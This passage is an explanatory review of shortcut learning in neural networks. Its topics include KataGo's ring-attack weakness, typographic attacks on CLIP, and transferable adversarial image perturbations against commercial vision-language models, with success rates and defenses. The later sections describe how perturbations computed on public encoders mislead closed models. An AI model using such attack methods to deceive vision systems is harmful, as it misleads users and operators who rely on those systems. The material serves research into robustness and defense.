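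Even then, a linear probe could accurately recover the bottom half from the network's activity when that half showed digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks. When the halves agreed only 99% or 95% of the time, the probe could recover all three kinds of image. So a network can fail to learn the intended property, but in these experiments that happened only when the easy cue was perfectly reliable and the intended property was much harder to learn.

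### Retraining only the last layer

If a network already computes the right features but weighs them badly, new weights in the last layer should be enough to correct it. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the rest of the network fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set of pictures in which every combination of bird and background was equally common.

On Waterbirds, accuracy for the hardest group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On a set of portraits, only 1% of which show blond men, accuracy for the hardest group at judging hair color rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The method also helped on two text datasets, though less.

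Retraining the last layer helped less with texture bias. Doing this on stylized pictures raised an ordinary ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81% when the whole network is trained on them. The last layer accounts for some of the preference for texture, but most of it comes from earlier layers.

The new last layer is in effect a linear probe that makes the network's decisions. It shows that the original network held the information in an easily readable form, but not that the network used it. The test with gray backgrounds is better evidence of use, because nobody changed the network between the two tests.

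Someone also has to know which property is accidental and find enough examples without it. Kirichenko and colleagues describe later work by Qiu and colleagues that relaxes this requirement by giving more weight to held-out examples on which the network does badly. They also report that Izmailov and colleagues found that ordinary training and methods designed to prevent shortcuts produce about equally good features, which supports the idea that the main problem is how the network weights its features.

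In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) are less optimistic. They examined how well the method works on medical data and why, and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the hardest group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations. Better accuracy on one group therefore doesn't prove that the network now bases its decisions on the intended property.

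### Hidden shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many developers now start from a general-purpose model and train a small classifier on its activations. Every system built on the model may inherit its shortcuts. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for these shortcuts in models that learn without category labels, including CLIP. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

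One test imitated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few scans of COVID patients were available. Kauffmann and colleagues combined 2,597 older chest X-rays, none from COVID patients, with 535 from a newer collection that included patients with and without the disease. They trained a classifier on the activations of PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%, and it classified every older scan correctly. But in the newer collection, it wrongly diagnosed COVID in 40% of the scans from patients without it.

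To find out why, they used a method that divides the similarity between two images into contributions from pairs of features, one in each image. In the examples they show, PubMedCLIP treated two COVID scans as similar because both had writing on them. Kauffmann and colleagues think this explains the false alarms, because a classifier that relies on writing can't reliably distinguish COVID scans from other scans in the newer collection.

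General-purpose models also used shortcuts. CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which were trained without captions, matched them by the truck. Adding the logo to every picture lowered the accuracy of a CLIP-based truck classifier from 85.0% to 80.5%.

Pictures of fish often include the person who caught them, and all three models matched such pictures by the people. When only pictures of people and fish were used and the classes were rebalanced, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for BarlowTwins. These losses are modest for models that match pictures by the people. Both still picked the right kind of fish more than three-quarters of the time, so they must have been using information from the fish or from other parts of the scene.

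Kauffmann and colleagues blame the learning methods more than the data. SimCLR and BarlowTwins train a model to represent two crops of the same photograph similarly, and a person in the middle of the picture usually appears in both. Recognizing the person is enough to match the crops, so training doesn't require the model to represent the fish prominently.

Improving the data can expose a shortcut. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple program, not a neural network, that detects factory defects by comparing each picture with pictures of flawless products. It missed 4% of defects at first, and 26% after they improved the way the pictures were resized, which removed some fine pixel-level detail.

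### Rings of stones in Go

People can disagree about what belongs to the concept "waterbird", but the board game Go has concepts with exact definitions. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Stones of the same color connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo is a Go program that combines a search through possible continuations with a network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start. According to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), this was a surprise because KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten professionals with the same advantage.

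Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions (called "visits") per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

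The attacker wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the attacker's games and beat a KataGo bot even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Scientific American quotes KataGo's creator, David Wu, as calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

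In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with these rings. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a later version that used only 32 visits of search per move. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 visits per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested more repairs. They attacked later versions of KataGo, put another version through nine rounds of attack and defense, and trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. The table shows how often ring attacks won. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the amount of search and the attackers' training varied.

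| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacks differed in the size of the ring and in the stones inside it, but people find all the variants about equally easy to defend against.

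### A near miss or a miscount?

Wu explained the error in a comment on the online post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of KataGo's network mostly passes information between neighboring points. A natural way to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals from stone to stone in one direction, adding each stone's liberties along the way. The totals stop at the ends of a line or a branching group, but in a ring they can keep going. Over 40 layers, a total could travel twice around a ring of 20 stones and include each liberty twice, so a group in danger would seem safe.

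Wu was more than 70% confident that something like this was happening. Editing a misjudged position to break the ring, while leaving the inner group surrounded, removes the misjudgment. Large rings that matter probably occur in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method. Wu, writing as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, added that two other Go networks had the same problem and that all such networks seem to learn "one wrong algorithm or another".

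Another participant in the discussion of the post argued that KataGo has therefore learned a concept very close to that of liberties but distinct from it. The number of liberties is the size of a set, so each empty point counts once. KataGo's running total matches this number on almost every board in normal play but differs from it on large rings. If Wu is right, this concept fits the definition of an alien concept well.

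But the running total may just be a limited way of computing the right quantity. To avoid counting a point twice, a network has to keep track of which points it has already counted, and this takes more memory. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code that follows connections from place to place and forget to mark the places already visited. The code works until the connections form a loop. A programmer who makes this mistake when counting liberties still knows what a liberty is.

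More computation helps to some extent, as it should if limited computation is the problem. *Beyond the Board* reports that the attack on the December 2023 version won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536. The need to pass information between neighbors can't be the whole explanation, because the vision transformer failed too, and a transformer can relate distant points directly. But a transformer also has a fixed number of layers, and Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper one would do better.

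KataGo also corrects its estimate through search. The search follows the real rules of capture, and once it reaches the loss of the ring, the estimated chance of winning drops sharply. The correction is like that of the woman who bites into the perfumed peach and complains that the smell fooled her. This suggests that KataGo as a whole has the right standard for when a group is lost, even if its network has a bad way of predicting it.

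The network itself is harder to defend. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring in one of them. The network's activity was similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few places in layer 26. So the network responds to the ring, but this difference could be the miscount itself. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that the correct answer was present but unused in the bird example, and nobody has shown the same for this network.

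A language model trained to play Go has a similar problem with an even simpler concept. A group is in *atari* when it has exactly one liberty left. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) gave the model pairs of positions in which the same move put a group in atari in only one of the two. The model got both positions right in 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it answered "atari" both times. It may have learned what groups with few liberties tend to look like instead of learning to count liberties.

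People take shortcuts as well. Students memorize chapters without understanding them, and most people recognize objects faster in their usual surroundings. KataGo's failure to learn much from its mistakes counts most against its network. It trained on many rings and still lost to new ones. By contrast, a programmer who finds the loop bug can fix it for loops of every size, and a Go player who understands one ring attack can defend against the others.

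## When CLIP reads the label instead of seeing the object

CLIP, which matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo, is also easy to mislead with written words. If someone writes "iPod" on a note and sticks it to an apple, CLIP may label a photograph of the apple "iPod". Researchers call this a typographic attack. Unlike an invisible perturbation, the note is something people can see, and they understand it without mistaking the apple for an iPod.

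### Why captions teach a network to read

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a list of the same length. It trains on pictures from the internet and their captions. At each step, it receives N pictures with their N captions and has to work out which belong together. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture i and caption j, the probability it gives to the right caption for picture i is:

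pᵢ = exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / [exp(sᵢ₁/τ) + exp(sᵢ₂/τ) + ... + exp(sᵢN/τ)]

The number τ controls how much a small difference in similarity matters. The loss combines the average of −ln pᵢ with the same quantity for choosing a picture to go with each caption. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of an apple", and picks the category whose caption is most similar to the picture.

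Reading text in images helps CLIP match them to captions. Suppose a picture shows a chocolate bar and ten of the captions mention chocolate bars. If CLIP can't tell the bars apart by shape or color, it gives the right caption a probability of about 0.1, for a loss of 2.3. If it can read the brand on the wrapper and only one caption names that brand, the loss falls almost to zero. The loss depends only on the probabilities CLIP assigns, so it is the same whether CLIP reached them by recognizing the object or by reading its label. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) suggests that CLIP confuses words with objects because text on products and signs often appears next to the thing it names.

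### Units that respond to faces and names

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined single units in CLIP's image encoder. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, real spiders and the written word "spider". Another responds to the color yellow and the words "banana" and "lemon". By contrast, a unit in an older image network responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

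OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, compares the Spider-Man unit to a well-known human brain cell that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. The unit looks like good evidence for shared concepts because, like the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, it responds to very different presentations of one subject.

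Goh and colleagues are more cautious. They avoid the term "concept neurons" because it might encourage people to read too much into the units. The units also respond, though more weakly, to related things, so a unit for "morning" responds to pictures of breakfast. They compare the units to features that detect the topic of a text. A topic detector should respond to both a picture of a spider and the word "spider", because both suggest that a caption will be about spiders.

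### How often the attack works

The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reproduces the best-known example, an apple that CLIP mistook for an iPod because of a handwritten note. To measure how often such attacks succeed, Goh and colleagues printed a word eight times, at fixed positions, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They classified them with a linear probe on CLIP's activity, which was right 74.2% of the time without the words. They counted an attack as successful if the target category became the most likely one.

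| Target category | Text added | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 36.4% |

The most effective attacks succeeded 97% of the time while changing only about 7% of the pixels. The researchers had searched for text that worked well, so a random word would succeed less often.

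The attack can exploit associations as well as names, since "meow" isn't a word for a cat. But CLIP may connect a word's spelling to its meaning only late in the network. In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) compared synonyms that look different with similar-looking words that differ in meaning. Clear differences in meaning appeared only in the network's final block. Wang and Ma attribute most of the earlier improvement to the network getting better at telling spellings apart.

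### The Stroop effect

Words interfere with human perception too. In the Stroop task, people name the color of the ink a word is printed in. If the word "green" is printed in red, they answer more slowly and make more mistakes. When Goh and colleagues had CLIP classify such pictures by color, it made mistakes very often. They point out that CLIP can't slow down to compensate for a harder task, as people do.

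The comparison suggests that interference from a word isn't enough to show that a concept is defective. Someone who says "green" by mistake still knows what red is, and can report either the ink or the word when asked. A brain cell that responds to both Halle Berry and her name doesn't make anyone mistake the name for the woman, because the rest of the brain distinguishes the two. CLIP's units would be evidence of confusion only if the rest of CLIP failed to distinguish a word from the object it names.

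### Word and object inside CLIP

Materzyńska and colleagues used only CLIP's image encoder to test how closely it associates a word with the thing the word names. They compared each ImageNet photograph with pictures of the written category names. CLIP picked the right name 10.6% of the time. Guessing would give 0.1%, so the encoder connects words with objects, but only weakly. When the names were given as text captions instead of pictures, the same model was right 63.4% of the time.

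CLIP could also read meaningless strings of letters, so its reading doesn't depend on what a word means. Given a picture of a random string, it picked the matching typed string from 20,000 options 61.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for real words.

Materzyńska and colleagues then looked for a set of directions in CLIP's activity that carried information about objects but not about spelling. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading notes, using only these directions raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%. But accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 56.7% to 50.4%, so the separation was imperfect.

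Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced CLIP's reading of text in pictures to particular components. The versions of CLIP they studied are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches. In each layer, several components called attention heads collect information from the patches and add it to a running summary of the picture. CLIP compares the final summary with the captions. The researchers printed a wrong category name on each photograph and trained two linear probes at every layer, one to identify the object and the other the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half. By the last layer, the probe identified the word more than 99% of the time.

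To test whether CLIP uses this information, Hufe and colleagues ranked the heads by how much of their attention fell on text, then switched them off one at a time. They left a head off if this reduced the effect of misleading words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a full percentage point. In the smallest model, switching off 8 of 144 heads raised accuracy on the mislabeled photographs from 46.9% to 66.8%, and accuracy on ordinary photographs rose slightly. In the larger models, they switched off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads. When they forced these heads to attend more to the patches, the written word had a stronger effect on the answer.

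The altered models were 8 to 30 points worse at reading words, as one would expect if these heads do much of the reading. Hufe and colleagues found that locating the text with a separate program and blurring it stops the attack better. Unlike blurring, the experiment with the heads helps explain how CLIP works, because it shows that a small part of the network causes much of the error.

### Finding the reading heads without labels

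Hufe and colleagues needed photographs with known categories to choose the heads, but two later studies did not. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) generated random directions in each head's output and calculated whether they would become stronger if the head paid more attention to the text. They counted a head as a reading head if this effect was unusually large compared with other heads in the same layer. The method needed 1,280 images and took less than a minute. It still requires knowing where the text is, which is easy when the researchers have added it themselves.

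In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained an extra network to break each head's output into separate features, then compared the images that activated each feature. An object feature responds to images that look alike, such as pictures of mallards, while a reading feature responds to images that share little except similar writing, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Heads whose features respond to dissimilar images are therefore likely to be reading heads.

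The table gives accuracy averaged over the same five CLIP models. The *Dyslexify* figures come from a rerun in the second study.

| Heads switched off | Ordinary photographs | With handwritten notes | With words edited in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Chosen by *Dyslexify* | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Chosen with random directions | 81.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| Chosen by dissimilar images | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
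| Same, but only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by at most one point on average, but the largest model lost 2.9 points in one version of the later method. Switching a head off only when its output was unusually strong reduced that loss to 0.4 points. This version protects slightly less well but does not affect most pictures without text.

Several methods work about equally well, which is good evidence that the reading heads aren't a product of one way of searching. None removes the error completely, though some of the remaining mistakes may occur because the text covers part of the object.

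### Asking a direct question

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed everyday objects beside handwritten notes with unrelated words, such as the word "taxi" next to a clock. They also made a copy of each of the 1,162 pictures with the writing hidden by a patch of color. The 99 vision-language models like CLIP that they tested were, on average, 26 percentage points less accurate when the writing was visible.

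They then asked vision-language models, "What entity is depicted in the image?" The models had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would be right half the time. The first row of the table shows results for the CLIP encoder that all the LLaVA models use, tested by comparing the picture with captions.

| Model | Writing hidden | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's CLIP encoder alone | 99.2% | 33.9% |
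| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The largest LLaVA model was right 84.9% of the time, although its encoder on its own chose the written word about two-thirds of the time. So the encoder must have kept enough information to identify most of the objects. LLaVA's language model receives the activity for each image patch, while the caption test uses only the final summary. Larger language models usually made better use of the encoder's output. In a preliminary experiment, giving LLaVA a more resistant encoder didn't clearly help.

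Openly available models differed widely in other tests. In *REVAL* (2025), misleading text lowered accuracy by 1.24% for one model and 30% for another. In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text, and the models' average accuracy ranged from 44% to 70%. Switching off the reading heads in their encoders raised these averages by less than 2 points, far less than it helped CLIP, so most of the remaining errors probably have causes other than the text or depend on text that reaches the language model by another route.

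The error persisted in many models released in 2025, but the better commercial models in Westerhoff and colleagues' test rarely made it. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the older models' error rates may overstate the problem in the best current systems.

A model that ignored all text would pass these tests but be much less useful. *Read or Ignore?* (2025) therefore pairs two versions of the same scene, one where the model has to read the text and one where it has to ignore it. Recent models and existing defenses failed to do both well.

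### Concept, training or read-out?

People rely on labels too. Someone who finds white crystals in a jar marked "salt" will call them salt, and the label is good evidence because salt and sugar look alike. But when an apple is in plain view, a note with "iPod" written on it isn't evidence of what the object is.

CLIP's final score doesn't capture this distinction. As with the duck in front of a forest, we can treat the object and the word as adding separately to one score. Suppose the apple contributes 0.25 to the caption "a photo of an apple" and 0.10 to "a photo of an iPod", while the note contributes 0.02 and 0.20. The totals are 0.27 for the apple caption and 0.30 for the iPod caption, so CLIP answers "iPod". Without the note's contribution, the apple caption would score higher by 0.15.

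Switching off a few heads shouldn't separate apples from the word "apple" so well if CLIP had one category for both. The training task better explains why the score mixes them. Captions describe both what a picture shows and what is written in it, so a score that combines the two is often right. The training data also matter. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten copies of one CLIP design trained on different collections, and their accuracy on images with visible writing ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. Two of the copies were trained on different-sized versions of the same collection, and the one trained on the larger version was easier to fool (68.4%, compared with 80.1%). It may just have learned to read better, since a network that can't read can't be fooled this way.

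CLIP can't use the distinction it has partly preserved because its read-out only compares the image with captions. Someone taking the Stroop test knows whether to report the ink or the word, but CLIP gets no such instruction. Informal experiments soon after the discovery found that better-worded captions made the errors much less common. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) gives the image encoder an instruction, so that it can represent either the object or the text in the same picture. Instructing it to ignore the text makes it more resistant to attack.

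This is closer to a failure of performance than to an alien concept, but CLIP may still lack part of what people understand. A caption such as "an apple with a note saying iPod" could match the photo well just because it mentions both things. A stricter test would have CLIP choose between that caption and "an iPod with a note saying apple", which uses almost the same words. To choose correctly, CLIP would have to represent which is the object and which is only the label.

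## Manipulated images and large vision-language models

The handwritten notes that fool CLIP rarely fooled the best commercial models of 2025. Perturbations that leave a picture looking much the same to people are a harder problem. In tests from 2026, they often made leading vision-language models describe a picture as if it were a different one, which the experimenters had chosen. Success rates varied widely between models, but some were above 80%.

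### How pictures reach the language model

In a typical vision-language model, the vision encoder produces numbers for each patch of the picture, and a small network called a projector converts them into the form the language model uses for words. The language model receives the result along with the user's question and writes an answer.

If f is the encoder, M the projector and L the language model, the answer to a question q about a picture x is:

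answer = L(M(f(x)), q)

Suppose adding a perturbation δ to a photograph x of a pizza makes the encoder's output f(x + δ) identical to its output for a photograph of elephants. The language model then has no information indicating that the picture shows a pizza, so it will answer every question as it would for the elephants. Real perturbations achieve only an approximate match, but that is often enough to mislead the model.

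An attacker can mislead the whole system by attacking only its image encoder, which is often a small part of it. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) examined four open models in which the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the weights. Many systems also reuse CLIP or train their encoders in similar ways, and networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn some of the same features. A perturbation computed on several public encoders can therefore affect a commercial system whose encoder is secret.

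### Tests on leading models

In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried to make three leading models describe one picture as if it were another, the target. They changed each color value in the first picture by at most 16/255, or 6.3% of its range. The model wrote short captions for the manipulated picture and the target, and a separate language model scored the captions' similarity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or higher counting as a success. The table gives success rates for ImageNet photographs and for ObjectNet, a collection designed to avoid common biases in photographs.

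| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.1% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50.7% | 36.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36.8% | 17.3% |
| Average of six open models | 76.2% | 59.6% |

The models had reasoning turned off or set low. None of the studies discussed here tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, whose error rates could be quite different.

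*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) allows a fairer comparison between generations of models, because it uses the same 1,000 pairs of pictures and the same methods throughout. Its strongest method, also with a 6.3% perturbation, succeeded 69.6% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 61.4% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate fell from 82.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% for Claude Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Changing the method mattered more than changing the model. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, the best earlier method succeeded 25.0% of the time and the new one 55.7%. A low success rate may therefore mean only that nobody has found a better perturbation yet.

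The size of the perturbation also matters. In experiments by Shahgir and colleagues, one method succeeded against open models 69.0% of the time with perturbations of 6.3%, but only 25.4% of the time at 3.1%. Veerabadran and colleagues used perturbations of up to 6.3% in their untimed experiments, in which people named the perturbed pictures with few errors. But in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report that even perturbations of 3.1% or less can leave visible traces, especially in high-resolution pictures. They suggest that these traces may partly explain why the perturbations work on so many models.

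Making a model give a wrong answer is easier than making it give a particular wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues perturbed photographs of ten public figures by up to 3.1%, pushing each photograph toward each of the other nine people. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the intended person in 22% to 54%. Zini and colleagues found a wider gap with perturbations of 5% computed on each open model's own encoder. At least 93% of the new descriptions no longer matched the original picture, but 2% to 41% matched the target. A small language model judged the matches, so some of the mismatches may be differences in wording.

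### When perturbations don't carry over

Perturbations computed on one network can fail almost completely on another. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations of 6.3% on a ResNet-50. Those made with a basic method fooled the ResNet-50 99.6% of the time but a vision transformer only 7.5% of the time. A better method raised the transformer figure to 46.3%.

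One reason is that models rely on different parts of a picture. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) mapped which patches mattered most to several encoders and to LLaVA, which has its own CLIP encoder. To compare two maps, they took the most important fifth of the patches from each and divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. The result for LLaVA and one CLIP encoder was 0.11, the same as expected by chance, since two random fifths would share about 4% of the picture and together cover 36%. The patches most relevant to a written caption overlapped more with LLaVA's, at 0.22.

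When the same researchers aimed perturbations of about 3.1% at the caption-relevant regions, again using CLIP, they changed LLaVA's description 55.4% of the time. The rates were lower for Qwen2.5-VL (39.0%) and InternVL3 (41.2%), whose designs differ more from CLIP.

Some images are designed to control a vision-language system's behaviour, for example by making it break its rules. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues describe earlier research in which such images did not reliably work on other systems, while images that cause misrecognition consistently did. They attribute this to low-level visual representations that different systems share. If that is right, the systems' shared weakness is mainly in how they process images, and less in what their language models do afterwards.

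### Is the language model's concept intact?

This suggests a reply to the argument for alien concepts. A vision-language model may have an ordinary concept of "dog" in its language model but an unreliable image encoder feeding it. A reader of Krueger's post raised a similar possibility. Someone wearing goggles that replaced every pizza with elephants would talk about elephants when shown a pizza, but would still have the concept of pizza.

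One of the tests by Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues fits this well. They perturbed a picture of a box of Tylenol, a common painkiller, toward Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. When they asked Grok 4.2 whether the product was safe during pregnancy, it answered that it wasn't, and its explanation mentioned Roaccutane. The answer was right for Roaccutane and wrong for the box in the picture. Grok's knowledge of the drug seems to have been fine, but it was applying it to the wrong object. (The perturbation was unusually large, at 12.5%, because pictures with prominent text are harder to manipulate.)

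The size of the language model also seems to make little difference. Jia and colleagues succeeded 82.1% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion weights and 82.3% against the version with 72 billion. According to Zini and colleagues, the largest version has the same vision encoder as a version with 3 billion. If the problem were the language model's understanding of objects, a model ten times larger would probably do at least somewhat better.

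In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the language model matters more than this. They perturbed 200 photographs by up to 6.3% to try to make the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL write "A coconut." Even with access to the whole model, they counted only 38 photographs as susceptible and 153 as resistant. To follow the error through the model, they translated the activity at each stage into a ranking of all 152,064 tokens in its vocabulary and tracked the rank of "coconut".

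The perturbation had already raised the rank of "coconut" by 5,724 places for susceptible photographs and by 3,619 for a sample of resistant ones when the visual information entered the language model. By the last layer, the word ranked 3,754 places higher than normal for the susceptible photographs and 1,580 places lower than normal for the resistant ones. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder's output is corrupted about equally in both groups, and the language model then amplifies or suppresses the error.

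The first shift was more than 1.5 times as large for the susceptible photographs as for the others, so the corruption wasn't really equal. The researchers had also sorted the photographs partly by how far the encoder's representation had moved toward the target, so the sorting itself produced some of the difference at that stage. Another result raises doubts about the measurements. With "A" already written, "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th as the next token for all 200 photographs, with or without the perturbation. Arokiaraj and colleagues call this a constant of the model's architecture, but different photographs should change the ranking at least slightly, so the picture may not have affected this measurement at all.

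If the main finding holds up, the language model can sometimes correct bad visual evidence. That would go beyond the simple form of the reply, and it would also mean that the language model is partly responsible for the error when it amplifies it. The study covers one model and one target caption, and it didn't test whether the layers cause the difference by intervening on them.

The reply also leaves the encoder unexplained. Having a concept includes being able to sort things, and these systems sort pictures with their encoders. An encoder's category of "dog" could be alien even if the language model that uses its output has a human one.

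### Parts, contradictions and second looks

Unlike an image classifier, a vision-language model can answer further questions about an image it has misidentified. If a perturbation makes the encoder respond to a pizza as it would to elephants, the model should also describe trunks and large ears. If the model labels the image "elephants" but describes melted cheese, its category "elephant" apparently doesn't require an elephant's parts, which would be better evidence of an alien concept than if it had described trunks and ears.

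*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples of both coherent and mixed descriptions. Versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude described a perturbed image of a panda as a dog, and a perturbed image of a pizza as elephants in their natural environment. But when the target was a pair of scissors, descriptions of a bird shifted toward metallic or scissor-like features. These examples don't show how common each kind of description is.

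Similarity scores suggest that a complete substitution is uncommon. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results with a threshold of 0.9 instead of the usual 0.5. At 0.9, its strongest method succeeded 15.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.3% against GPT-5.4, both in their thinking modes. But two accurate captions of the same picture might score below 0.9. A better test would ask about one part at a time without naming the object, and compare the answers with those for the original and target images.

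A model with an intact concept might also notice when other evidence contradicts what its encoder supplies. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues perturbed a screenshot of a news article toward a photograph of a famous businessman. Although the headline named someone else, five of six models identified the person as the businessman in every attempt. With a similar screenshot, a model asked what the article *said* about the person gave the right name. The written evidence was therefore available, but the model hadn't used it when asked the more general question, which looks like a failure of performance. When the researchers perturbed only the photograph, none of the models made the mistake.

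*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, which can reason about images, sometimes mentioned suspicious visual artifacts but still gave the false description as its final answer.

The encoder's output can contain clues that a picture has been altered. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, measured how strongly CLIP matched each picture with many general phrases and trained a small network to recognize unusual patterns in these responses. The network detected many perturbed pictures, including some made by methods it hadn't trained on. So the encoder responds somewhat differently to a perturbed picture than to a real example of the target. But CLIP doesn't use this difference, and the detector doesn't show that a language model could.

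People who doubt what they see can look again, perhaps from another angle, but a model that zooms in on a perturbed picture still gets its information from the altered pixels. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one case in which zooming in and highlighting didn't recover the evidence the model needed. *RECAP* (2026) reports better results for a model trained to return to the picture while reasoning. It lost less accuracy when the researchers added noise, compressed the picture heavily or removed patches. Those changes are an easier test because they damage the picture without pushing the model toward a particular wrong answer.

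Filtering perturbed images before giving them to a model prevents some of the errors. Jia and colleagues tested this on six commercial models. Without a filter, the perturbations succeeded 85.5% of the time. Standard JPEG compression reduced this to 80.3%, replacing each pixel with the median of its neighborhood reduced it to 60.5%, and the best filter, a trained network, reduced it to 58.7%. Most of these errors therefore don't depend on the exact pixel values, which makes them harder to dismiss as accidents of how the image was presented.

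### More reasoning or a better encoder

If the language model has the right concepts, longer reasoning might help it catch the encoder's mistakes. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested this by varying how long OpenAI's o1 models reasoned, without adversarial training.

Longer reasoning has done little to protect models against perturbed images. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment* compares models with and without their thinking modes. With one attack method, the average similarity to the false target was 0.433 without thinking and 0.414 with it for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.268 and 0.264 for GPT-5.4, and 0.310 and 0.306 for Gemini 3 Flash.

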